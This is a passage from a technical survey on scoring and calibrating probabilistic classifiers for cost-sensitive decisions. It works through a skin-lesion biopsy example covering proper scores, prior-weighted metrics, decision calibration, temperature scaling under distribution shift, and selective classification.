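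h(M) = ∫ −U_c π(c) dc

for every possible set of forecasts. This is equivalent to saying that M and the weighted average cost always rank forecasts in the same order, including ties. The function h is there because only the order matters. Doubling a score, for example, changes none of its rankings.

For decisions with two outcomes and two actions, log loss, the Brier score and accuracy all meet the condition, with the weights in the table above. Calibration error can't meet it, because the effect of each forecast on the error depends on the other forecasts in its group, while the cost of one patient's biopsy doesn't depend on the forecasts for other patients. For example, raising one patient's probability reduces the group's calibration error if the other forecasts are too low and increases it if they are too high.

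None of these measures is decision-aligned when a clinic has a fixed number of appointments and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted probabilities. The proof uses a group in which nobody has the disease. Every selection is then equally useless, but some forecasts still score better than others. One such counterexample is enough to rule out alignment, so the result doesn't show how often a score would lead the clinic to choose the wrong classifier.

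### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the averaging can hide the difference between P and Q. Schneider and colleagues split the problem into one yes-or-no decision per class, such as whether the program should flag the case as a melanoma or whether it should flag it as a carcinoma. As before, a false flag costs c, a missed one costs 1 − c, and the program flags class k if p_k is above c. They show that log loss corresponds to the weight 1/c for every class.

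The true class costs something at every threshold above p_y, where the program fails to flag it. Its contribution is

∫ (1 − c)/c dc, from c = p_y to c = 1, which equals −ln p_y − 1 + p_y

The program falsely flags a wrong class k at every threshold c below p_k. Each false flag costs c and has weight 1/c, so these cancel and the class contributes p_k. Together the wrong classes contribute 1 − p_y, however the classifier divides the probability among them. Adding the true class's contribution gives −ln p_y. For P, Q and R, the true class contributes 3.615 and the wrong classes 0.990, for a total of 4.605. Log loss is therefore local even though it includes the cost of false flags, because p_y alone determines their total contribution.

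The Brier score uses a constant weight, so each wrong class contributes p_k². P and Q tie under the Brier score, log loss, and any other score whose weights are the same for all classes, because they contain the same probabilities in a different order.

Giving each class its own weight separates P and Q, but it can misrank other errors. Suppose the evaluator counts errors about moles more heavily than errors about carcinomas. Q then scores worse than P for a melanoma, as it should. But if the lesion is a keratosis, mistaking it for a mole also scores worse than mistaking it for a carcinoma, although the first mistake is harmless and the second leads to a needless biopsy. The evaluator needs costs that depend on the combination of action and true class, as in a cost matrix.

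In the biopsy example, both cancers have the same costs and so do both harmless lesions, so the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the two cancers and score the result as a two-outcome forecast. The next table compares this score with one based on separate decisions for the four classes. Both columns use a distribution of thresholds that Schneider and colleagues chose, which peaks at 0.10 and puts most of its weight on thresholds where a false alarm costs less than a miss.

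| Forecast | Four separate decisions, same weights | One decision: cancer or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| Q | 0.995 | 0.814 |
| R | 1.234 | 0.041 |

In the first column, P and Q are tied and R is the worst, since it would raise three false flags at most thresholds. In the second column, Q is by far the worst, and R has a small cost because a doctor with a threshold above 0.34 would send the patient home.

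If missing a melanoma were worse than missing a carcinoma, adding up the probabilities would no longer be enough. The evaluator could instead specify several complete cost matrices, compute the average realised cost under each, and take a weighted average of the results. This would still be a proper score, because a weighted average of proper scores is proper.

A cost matrix needs one column per action, and there are often few actions. The biopsy decision has two, so four diagnoses require eight entries, half of them zero. People sometimes object that such matrices become unmanageable, which can happen when every pair of classes needs its own cost. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of pairwise costs grows with the square of the number of classes. Four classes have 12 possible confusions, and 1,000 have 999,000.

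### Do prior-weighted scores predict which classifier is more useful?

Schneider and colleagues propose replacing the hidden weights in the usual scores with weights that evaluators choose openly. They call these weights a "prior", the term for what someone believes before seeing the data. They call the resulting scores "prior-weighted utility metrics". The evaluator picks a type of decision, judges which costs are plausible, and averages the realised cost over them.

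For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers weight thresholds by the Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at 0.10, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Ninety percent of the weight lies between thresholds of 0.033 and 0.364, which correspond to ratios of about 29 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. The doctor's threshold of 0.048 falls inside this range.

In their main experiment, they trained ten kinds of model on each of five public datasets and repeated the test 100 times with different divisions of the data. They ranked the models once by each score and once by the results of the decisions, then measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. These are the medians for yes-or-no decisions:

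| Dataset | Prior-weighted | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Radar signals | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Mushrooms | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Sonar signals | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The prior-weighted score did best on every dataset, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers drew the costs of the test decisions from the same distribution they had built into the score. They therefore repeated the experiment with distributions that peaked at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. The prior-weighted score did only slightly worse and remained among the best even in the most extreme case.

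Results for selecting a fixed number of cases were less consistent. The score designed for this decision had a correlation of 1.00 on the mushroom data, but 0.09 on the sonar data and −0.11 on the radar data. On the bank data it had a correlation of 0.62, while the Brier score, which is not decision-aligned for this task, had 0.63. So a score that is not strictly aligned with a decision can still be about as useful in a particular application as one that is.

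In a smaller experiment with more than two classes, the prior-weighted score only tied with the Brier score. The experiment used the same weights for every class, so neither score could distinguish failures like P from failures like Q. The result therefore doesn't show what class-specific costs would add.

Three case studies used real payoffs that the researchers had not built into their scores. In the first, a wind-farm operator must offer electricity a day in advance and may pay a penalty if the farm produces more or less than promised. Models forecast the output of a Belgian wind farm for December 2024, and a formula turned the forecasts into offers. The two prior-weighted scores each had a median correlation of 0.16 with the operator's payoff. The middle 90 percent of the results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other. The median correlation was −0.16 for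 log loss and 0.09 for squared error.

Both intervals include zero, so the evidence is too weak to support the claim by Schneider and colleagues that only the prior-weighted scores have a stable positive agreement with the payoff. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.16 means that the score and the payoff put about 58 percent of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The study also covers only one farm and one month.

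The other two cases were more encouraging. In one, a lender approved or refused credit, and the cost of each error depended on the customer. The prior-weighted score for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the lender's results, although the customers' thresholds in one of the two datasets were far from the assumed ones. In the other, an investor divided a fixed budget among risky private loans, and the score for selecting a few cases came second.

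### Plausible ranges and decision curves

An evaluator can set a lower and an upper limit for the threshold and ignore everything outside them, instead of choosing a curve such as Beta(2, 10). Flores, Schiff and their co-authors propose this in response to Assel and colleagues, who had argued that the Brier score averages over cost ratios that no clinician would find plausible. Their example is a lymph-node biopsy, for which only thresholds between about 5 and 20 percent might matter.

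The evaluator moves any probability outside the range of thresholds to the nearest limit. She then computes the squared error and subtracts the smallest squared error possible within the range for that outcome. For thresholds from 0.04 to 0.10, a missed cancer is between 24 and 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Q's combined cancer probability of 0.02 becomes 0.04, and its score is 0.96² − 0.90², or 0.112. P and R both score zero, because every doctor whose threshold is in the range would take a biopsy under either forecast. A harmless lesion that they would all biopsy scores 0.10² − 0.04², or 0.008. The missed cancer therefore counts about 13 times as much as the needless biopsy.

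Decision curves avoid averaging altogether. Medical statisticians use them to plot a classifier's "net benefit" at each threshold c:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × c / (1 − c)

The shares of detected cancers and needless biopsies are both fractions of all patients. The factor c/(1 − c), where c is the threshold, expresses needless biopsies in units of detected cancers. At a threshold of 1/21 the factor is 1/20, so 20 needless biopsies offset one detected cancer. A higher net benefit is better, and biopsying no one has a net benefit of zero.

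At a hospital where 10 percent of the lesions are melanomas, the doctor would, as before, biopsy 30 percent of the benign lesions with A and 10 percent with B. For simplicity, these shares are the same at every threshold shown.

| Needless biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Threshold | A | B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.4% | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
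| 12 | 7.7% | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.046 | 0.067 | −0.080 |

The curves cross at a ratio of 12, so A is the better choice if a missed cancer is worse than 12 needless biopsies, and B is better if it is less bad. The hospital only needs to decide whether its ratio is above or below 12.

However, decision curves that cross inside the plausible range don't show which classifier is better overall. Flores, Smith and their co-authors remark that proponents of decision curves have avoided measuring the area under them. That area would be hard to interpret. Net benefit is calculated by dividing the average cost by 1 − c and subtracting the result from the share of patients with the disease, so the unit of cost changes along the curve. The bounded Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the costs themselves over the range.

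### Uncertain class shares

The bounded Brier score and decision curves assume that the share of patients with the disease stays the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* also averages the costs over a range of shares. For each share, the evaluator corrects the forecasts for label shift, chooses the actions again, and reweights the test cases to match. The paper derives a variant of log loss that computes this average. It uses simple lower and upper limits because clinicians can judge these more easily than the parameters of a Beta distribution.

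The evaluator has to choose the actions again after correcting the probabilities, because the correction can move patients across the threshold. At a hospital where 10 percent of lesions are cancers, a cancer probability of 0.20 is well above the doctor's biopsy threshold of 0.048. At a clinic where only 2 percent are cancers, the corrected probability is 0.044, slightly below the threshold, so the doctor would not order a biopsy.

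This makes an evaluation more robust to label shift but not to other shifts. The method only reweights existing cases, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that none of them show. If B returns forecast Q only for photographs taken in bright light, and the test set contains no such photographs, changing the assumed share of melanomas won't reveal the fault. Flores, Smith and colleagues also treat only two classes, so they don't address how probability is divided among several wrong classes.

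### Learning a score from results

Sometimes nobody can write down the costs, but people can observe or simulate what happens when they act on the forecasts. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) proposes learning a score from such results. For example, a shop may use demand forecasts to decide how much to order. Simulating the business for every new forecasting model would be slow, so the shop simulates its profits for some forecasts and trains a neural network to adjust an ordinary score to match those profits. It can then use the adjusted score to compare new models quickly.

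The network adjusts only the weights in the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities, so that errors in some ranges of demand count more than errors in others. It is limited to the weights because an arbitrary formula could reward dishonest forecasts. The score remains proper as long as the weights are never negative. The researchers also prove that, within the class of transformations they consider, the only others that keep every proper score proper are these: stretching or compressing the scale of the outcomes and forecasts in the same way, multiplying the score by a positive number, and adding a constant.

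Because of these limits, the learned score can't always match the results exactly. Suppose a forecast is uniform between 0 and 1. Log loss is then zero wherever the outcome falls in that range, while the continuous ranked probability score varies from 1/12, if the outcome is in the middle, to 1/3, if it is at either end. Since log loss is constant here, no transformation of it can reproduce that variation.

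Shahroudi and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of single quantities, so how well it would work for diagnoses is uncertain. A similar method could learn a cost matrix from patients' outcomes, but distribution shift would make this difficult. If failures like Q were rare at the first hospital, its data would show little about their consequences, and the learned score might give them almost any weight.

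### Disputed costs, chosen weights and new uses

Many people distrust scores of this kind because they turn moral judgements into numbers, such as how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Patients differ on such questions, so a single ratio can't represent everyone's preferences. Flores, Schiff and their co-authors mention prostate cancer, where a missed case may lead to death and needless treatment may cause impotence.

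But leaving out the costs is also a judgement about them. A hospital that picks the more accurate classifier treats missing a melanoma and mistaking a mole for one as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. People can also disagree about the exact ratio and still choose the same classifier. In the example with A and B, people who favour ratios of 15, 20 and 40 would all choose A.

If the disagreement is wider, an evaluator can look for a score that limits the excess cost for the group it serves worst. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) assumes several groups of users with different thresholds and derives weights with the best guarantee for the worst-off group. In an example with three groups, that group's excess cost was at most 1.22 times the excess score, compared with 1.75 times for the Brier score. However, the better guarantee did not reliably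 produce better models. When Sharma trained simple models on artificial data, log loss did best for the worst-off group in one setting, and the new score and the Brier score performed almost the same in the other. Sharma had substantial help from an AI system and reports no independent check, so readers should treat the proofs with some caution.

Letting evaluators choose the weights also creates an opportunity for manipulation. A company that sells B could declare that a missed cancer is as bad as five needless biopsies and truthfully report that B has the higher net benefit. Schneider and colleagues warn about this. They recommend that evaluators derive the weights from the intended use, publish them, and repeat the comparison with other plausible weights, for example after moving the peak by half. They also advise against tuning the weights on the data. It would also help if the hospital,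 rather than the seller, fixed the weights before anyone saw the results. A seller can manipulate a comparison based on the usual scores too, by choosing whichever score makes the product look best.

More seriously, a score fitted to one decision can mislead people who use the classifier for another. A's realised cost on the 1,000 melanomas is zero, although it misidentifies 200 of them as carcinomas. This is harmless if the laboratory examines every biopsy independently. But suppose the hospital later uses the same probabilities to reserve surgery within days for patients with melanoma. Under A, 200 of these patients would miss urgent surgery, compared with 150 under B, so B would be the better choice for them.

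Schneider and colleagues suggest reporting scores for at least two kinds of decision, together with log loss, the Brier score and calibration error. For a skin-lesion classifier, a hospital could report the cost of the biopsy decisions, the cost of the surgery decisions and the log loss. It should also break down the costs by patient group, since the average can be low even when costs are high for a minority of patients.

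## Does good calibration protect decisions under shift?

A hospital that can't agree on how bad each kind of error is might ask for a calibrated classifier, one whose probabilities match observed frequencies. With more than two classes, calibration can mean three things.

Top-class calibration means that the classifier's confidence matches how often its label is right. When the highest probability is 0.90, for example, the label is right 90 percent of the time. Class-wise calibration requires a match for each class, so that 2 percent of all lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.02 are melanomas. Full calibration requires a match for the whole probability vector, so that among all lesions that receive forecast R, 1 percent are melanomas and each of the other three classes makes up 33 percent.

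Top-class calibration doesn't constrain how the classifier divides the remaining probability. Suppose the classifier gives each of 100 lesions probabilities of (0.01, 0.01, 0.90, 0.08) for melanoma, carcinoma, mole and keratosis. If 90 are moles and ten are melanomas, the 0.90 confidence is exactly right. But the two cancers have a combined probability of only 0.02, so the doctor sends all 100 patients home. The expected cost is 40, but the realised cost is 200, compared with 90 if the doctor had biopsied everyone.

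Class-wise calibration can fail her too. In the next example, a classifier gives each of four vectors to 100 lesions.

| Vector | Melanomas | Carcinomas | Moles | Keratoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02, 0.86, 0.10) | 4 | 4 | 86 | 6 |
| (0.02, 0.20, 0.68, 0.10) | 0 | 18 | 68 | 14 |
| (0.20, 0.02, 0.68, 0.10) | 18 | 0 | 68 | 14 |
| (0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10) | 22 | 22 | 50 | 6 |

Of the 200 lesions with a melanoma probability of 0.02, four are melanomas, which is 2 percent. The other probabilities also match the observed frequencies, so the classifier has perfect class-wise and top-class calibration. The doctor discharges the patients in the first row because their combined cancer probability is 0.04, just below her threshold of 1/21. Yet eight of them have cancer, so discharging them costs 160, while biopsies would have cost 92. Both cancer probabilities are too low for these patients.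 Checking one class at a time misses this because it averages them with other patients whose probabilities are too high.

Full calibration would solve the problem, but checking it takes too much data. Even a classifier that reported probabilities only in steps of 0.1 could produce 286 different probability vectors with four classes and 92,378 with ten. With 100 cases per vector, the evaluator would need 28,600 cases for four classes and over nine million for ten. Many of these vectors would never occur, but real classifiers report much finer probabilities, which allow many more vectors. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, point out that the number of distinct vectors, and therefore the amount of data needed, can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

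### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, which Ovadia and colleagues reported for corrupted images, is the usual measure of top-class calibration. The evaluator sorts the n cases into B groups, or bins, by confidence. If bin b contains n_b cases with an average confidence of c_b, and the label is right in a share a_b of them, the error is

(n_1/n) |a_1 − c_1| + … + (n_B/n) |a_B − c_B|

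Here is an example with 100 cases:

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The expected calibration error is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Evaluators can also compute this error for the probability of a single class, or average it over all classes to measure class-wise calibration.

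Measured calibration error can depend heavily on how predictions are binned. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to skin lesions. Suppose half the lesions are cancers and a classifier gives every lesion a cancer probability of 0.50, so its calibration error is zero. An improved version gives the cancers 0.51 and the harmless lesions 0.49. Without bins, its error is 0.49, because all the lesions at 0.51 are cancers and none at 0.49 are. With an odd number of equally wide bins, both values fall into the middle bin and the error is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.50 separates them and the error is 0.49 again.

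### Calibration for particular decisions

The doctor has only two actions, so she doesn't need every possible probability vector to be right. Zhao and colleagues therefore define decision calibration relative to a family of cost matrices. For each matrix, the average cost predicted from the classifier's probabilities must equal the average realised cost. This must hold whether the user takes the least-cost actions for her own matrix or those for any other matrix in the family.

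A hospital whose cost matrix belongs to the family then gets two guarantees. It can predict its average cost before it knows any diagnoses, and none of the other rules would lower that cost. The second guarantee holds because the hospital's own rule has the lowest predicted cost and the predicted costs of all the rules are correct. Both guarantees concern averages over a population, so they don't apply to individual patients.

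The older kinds of calibration are special cases. Top-class calibration is enough for users who name one class or abstain at a fixed loss. Class-wise calibration is enough for users who ask about one class at a time, and full calibration is enough for everyone. The doctor asks about two cancers together, so she is in neither of the first two groups.

To measure decision calibration, an evaluator groups the cases by the action a rule recommends and compares the average vector in each group with the actual class shares. For the four vectors above, the doctor's rule discharges only the patients in the first row. Their average vector is (0.02, 0.02, 0.86, 0.10), but the actual shares are 0.04, 0.04, 0.86 and 0.06. Zhao and colleagues correct such errors by adding the difference to every vector in the group, then search for the rule with the largest remaining error and repeat. One correction here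 raises the combined cancer probability to 0.08, so the doctor takes biopsies.

With a fixed number of actions, the amount of data needed to check decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of classes. The computation is harder, because the check requires finding the worst decision rule. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for two actions, so in practice researchers use an approximate search.

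Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. Before recalibration, the realised loss from treatment decisions was generally much higher than the predicted loss. Afterwards, the two almost matched. In a broader test with 500 randomly generated loss matrices, the decisions improved only slightly. The researchers split the images at random, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the method would perform at a new hospital.

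### Checking expected costs more closely

An average over all discharged patients can be right even if the expected costs are too low for some of them and too high for others. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, propose a check that looks at different levels of expected benefit. They call the benefit "utility", which for the doctor is minus the cost, and scale it to lie between −1 and 1. If v_i is the utility that the vector predicts for case i and u_i is the utility realised, the utility calibration error is the largest value of

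|sum of (u_i − v_i) over all cases with v_i in I| / n

over all intervals I. The evaluator doesn't choose any bins, because the formula finds the worst interval. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases and doesn't grow with the number of classes.

When the calibration error is small, the utility users expect is close to what they will get on average, at every common level of expected utility, but their decisions may still not be the best possible. Hegazy and colleagues prove a more limited result for users who act when the expected utility exceeds a threshold. Adjusting the expected utilities without changing their order could improve these users' results by at most twice the calibration error.

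Dividing by n makes rare failures hard to see. Suppose 1 percent of patients receive forecast Q and are sent home, but all of them have melanoma, while the predictions for everyone else are right. The expected loss from sending these patients home is 0.40 each, and the actual loss is 20. If losses are scaled so that the worst is 1, the gap is 0.98 for each of these patients, but the utility calibration error is only about 0.01, which an evaluator could easily consider negligible.

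Errors can also cancel when classes form a tree. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) shows that the difference between realised and expected utility is a sum of contributions, one from each branching point. Suppose, for this example only, that the loss is 30 for a missed melanoma and 10 for a missed carcinoma. The classifier gives each cancer a probability of 0.02, so the expected loss from a discharge is 0.80. If 8 percent of these patients actually have cancer, and every case is a carcinoma, the average realised loss is also 0.80.

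| Branching point | Classifier's error | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or harmless | Cancer has 0.04 instead of 0.08 | +0.80 |
| Melanoma or carcinoma | Half of the cancers are melanomas instead of none | −0.80 |

Utility calibration finds no error here, but the hierarchical version finds both errors because it measures each contribution before adding them up. This could matter after a move to another hospital. If half the cancers there are melanomas and nothing else changes, the realised cost doubles to 1.60.

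In an artificial example with eight classes, Futami and colleagues first corrected only the total error, and the errors at individual branching points remained even with more data. When they corrected the branching points one by one, both kinds of error fell. The method requires the tree and the utilities in advance, and like ordinary utility calibration, it doesn't guarantee good decisions.

### The cost of trusting a miscalibrated forecast

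Another approach measures how much users lose by taking the probabilities at face value. Gopalan and Hu describe the calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced for forecasts of two outcomes, such as cancer or harmless. It compares a user who trusts the forecasts with one who knows how often cancer actually occurs after each forecast. The loss is the largest difference between their average payoffs across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. A small loss therefore guarantees that no user with payoffs in this range loses much, on average, by trusting the forecasts.

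If E is the expected calibration error for the probability of cancer, without bins, then

E² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2E

With E = 0.05, the loss lies between 0.0025 and 0.10. It can reach 0.10 if the forecast is always 0.50 and the true probability is always 0.55, because a user who has to bet on one of the outcomes may choose the less likely one every time. The loss is close to 0.0025 if the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range and each is 0.05 too high, because only a few of them are then close to any one threshold.

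The upper limit is too weak to help the doctor. Her worst cost is 20, so a loss of 0.10 corresponds to a cost of 2 per patient, while biopsying everyone costs at most 1. Calibration errors that look small can therefore allow bad decisions when one mistake is much worse than the other.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple and popular way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides all the raw scores by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the formula turns them into probabilities:

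p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases not used for training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

If only the probabilities are available, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots. For forecast Q, the square root of 0.97 is 0.985 and the square root of each of the three 0.01 values is 0.1, so the four roots add up to 1.285 before rescaling.

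| Class | Q | Square root | Q at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| Carcinoma | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| Mole | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.77 |
| Keratosis | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

The two cancers now have a combined probability of 0.16, well above 1/21. Discharge has an expected cost of 3.11 and biopsy 0.84, so the doctor takes a biopsy, although mole is still by far the most probable class. Any temperature above about 1.25 would have changed her decision.

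But the same temperature also softens the forecasts for harmless lesions. Suppose a classifier gives mole a probability of 99.5 percent and divides the rest equally among the other classes. At a temperature of 2, the combined cancer probability rises from 0.3 percent to 7 percent, which is above the doctor's threshold of 4.8 percent, so she takes a biopsy. For forecasts of this shape, the new temperature has the same effect as lowering her threshold to about 0.13 percent. If 1,000 patients with moles receive such forecasts, the needless biopsies do as much harm as 50 missed cancers. Softening reduces the total harm only if more than one in 21 of the additional biopsies finds a cancer.

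Temperature scaling can work well without distribution shift. Hegazy and colleagues applied it to a large ImageNet classifier, and the top-class calibration error fell from 9.5 to 2.1 percentage points. They also measured utility calibration for users interested in single classes or shortlists, and the worst error fell from 0.124 to 0.045. A method that repeatedly corrected the worst of these errors reduced it further, to 0.022, but the comparison favours this method because it was designed to minimise that error.

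### Why calibration on old data does not carry over

Calibration describes how often each class occurs among the cases that receive a given forecast. At a new hospital, different cases may receive that forecast. Suppose that 1,000 lesions at the old hospital receive forecast Q, of which 970 are moles and ten belong to each of the other classes. Q is fully calibrated there, so temperature scaling does not change it. The new hospital photographs every lesion in bright light, which the classifier associates with moles. There, 300 of 1,000 lesions that receive Q are melanomas, a change the old data could not have revealed.

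Calibration can fail even under covariate shift, where the probability of each class for a given input stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives a cancer probability of 0.02 to two equally common kinds of lesion, one that is never cancer and one that is cancer in 4 percent of cases. A hospital that sees only the second kind will find twice as many cancers as the classifier predicts.

Here, the developers could give the second kind more weight when they recalibrate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that such weighting requires the class probabilities for each input to stay the same and the old data to cover every kind of case found in the new data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that these methods use the new, unlabelled cases only to calculate the weights. The calibration still relies on the old cases, so it would not detect a new relation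 between light and disease.

### Recent experiments on recalibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested how well calibration carries over between collections of blood-cell images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 15 existing image models to recognise five types of white blood cell, then tested it on three collections from other laboratories and devices. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points.

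| Test images and method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 0.4 |
| New collections, no recalibration | 35 |
| New collections, temperature fitted to old data | 32 |
| New collections, image features rescaled without labels | 29 |
| New collections, rescaled features and a temperature from old data | 25 |
| New collections, temperature fitted to new labelled data | 7 |

The classifiers were already so well calibrated on the original images that the best temperature was close to 1, so temperature scaling changed almost nothing elsewhere. Using labels from the new collections helped much more, but the researchers treat this as an ideal case because a laboratory usually lacks such labels when it starts using a classifier. A standard label-shift correction, which estimates the new class shares, lowered average macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and class shares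 because it could not correct for the different appearance of the images.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks made separate yes-or-no predictions for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The temperatures fitted to data from the first hospital system were between 0.75 and 0.82, which made the probabilities more extreme.

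| Network and finding | Calibration error before | After | Confidence when wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

Calibration on the new X-rays hardly changed. This is more informative than the result Zhang and colleagues emphasise, that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. That rise follows from the arithmetic, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every yes-or-no answer, right or wrong. The researchers fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, so a larger sample might have produced different temperatures.

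*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for satellite images. A temperature fitted to clear images barely changed one model's calibration error on images with simulated clouds, which was 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling.

These experiments measure top-class calibration, but the other kinds can get worse too. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on two collections of digit images had a class-wise calibration error about eight times as large on a third collection as on the first two.

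In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a more successful approach that needs no labels from the new setting. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including detecting eye disease and classifying animals, and tested them under realistic shifts. When they fitted the temperature, they added unrelated photographs of textures, usually about one for every ten ordinary images. For single models, this improved calibration under shift across the tasks, even the medical ones, plausibly because the unfamiliar images raise the temperature and so make the probabilities less extreme.

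The improvement often came with worse calibration on the original data. In ensembles, the texture images often made calibration worse. For these, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging. Models pretrained on very large image collections were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever method the researchers used.

None of these experiments measured the harm that decisions caused. In the blood-cell study, even the temperature fitted to new labels may have left the wrong classes with misleading probabilities. A hospital with a few labels of its own can check a decision more directly. If it follows up 62 randomly chosen discharged patients and finds no cancer, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 21 of all discharged patients have cancer. At that rate, discharge does less harm than biopsy for the group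 as a whole, but a small subgroup, such as patients photographed in bright light, could still contain many melanomas.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

Ferrer and Ramos observed that a classifier that returns the hospital's class shares for every case is calibrated but useless. It even passes the decision calibration test for every cost matrix. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by requiring that recalibration not worsen the Brier score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures for the same reason.

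In the earlier example, where 10 percent of the lesions are melanomas, such a classifier would lead the doctor to biopsy everyone. That would cost more than three times as much as using classifier A, although A is badly calibrated because it confidently mistakes a fifth of the melanomas for carcinomas.

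## How should classifiers that abstain or name several classes be assessed?

Instead of acting on every forecast, a hospital can refer doubtful cases to a specialist or use a program that names several possible diagnoses. Both approaches work only if the cases the classifier gets wrong also look doubtful. Forecast R looks doubtful because it divides nearly all the probability equally among three wrong classes, but Forecast Q doesn't, because it gives mole a probability of 0.97.

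### Keeping some cases and referring the rest

In selective classification, the classifier labels a case only if a confidence measure, usually the highest probability it assigns to any class, exceeds a threshold. It refers the rest for review. An evaluator needs both the share of cases labelled and the error rate among them. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, calculate both on the shifted data, since those are the cases the classifier will receive in use.

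Suppose a program labels ten lesions with the following confidence.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The wrong label at 0.97 comes from forecast Q and the one at 0.33 from forecast R. Raising the threshold gives these results:

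| Threshold | Share kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate among cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.96 | 20% | 1 | 50% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases kept. Normally the error rate falls as the program keeps fewer cases. Here it rises again at the end, because Q passes every threshold below 0.97 and makes up a growing part of the remaining cases. R is the first case the program refers.

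The area under the curve is the average error rate over all possible numbers of cases kept. It is 0.27 for these ten lesions. If the four wrong labels had been the ones with the lowest confidence, it would have been 0.11, the best possible value for a program that gets four of ten wrong.

Forecast P, which gives carcinoma a probability of 0.97, would pass the same thresholds as Q, and the curve would count it as the same error. A rule based on costs separates them. Under this rule, a case is referred if even the best action has a higher expected cost than a referral. Liang and his co-authors trace the rule to work by Chow in 1970. In the biopsy example, the best action has an expected cost of 0.02 under P, 0.40 under Q and 0.66 under R. If a referral costs 0.30, the doctor takes a biopsy under P and refers the patient under Q and R.

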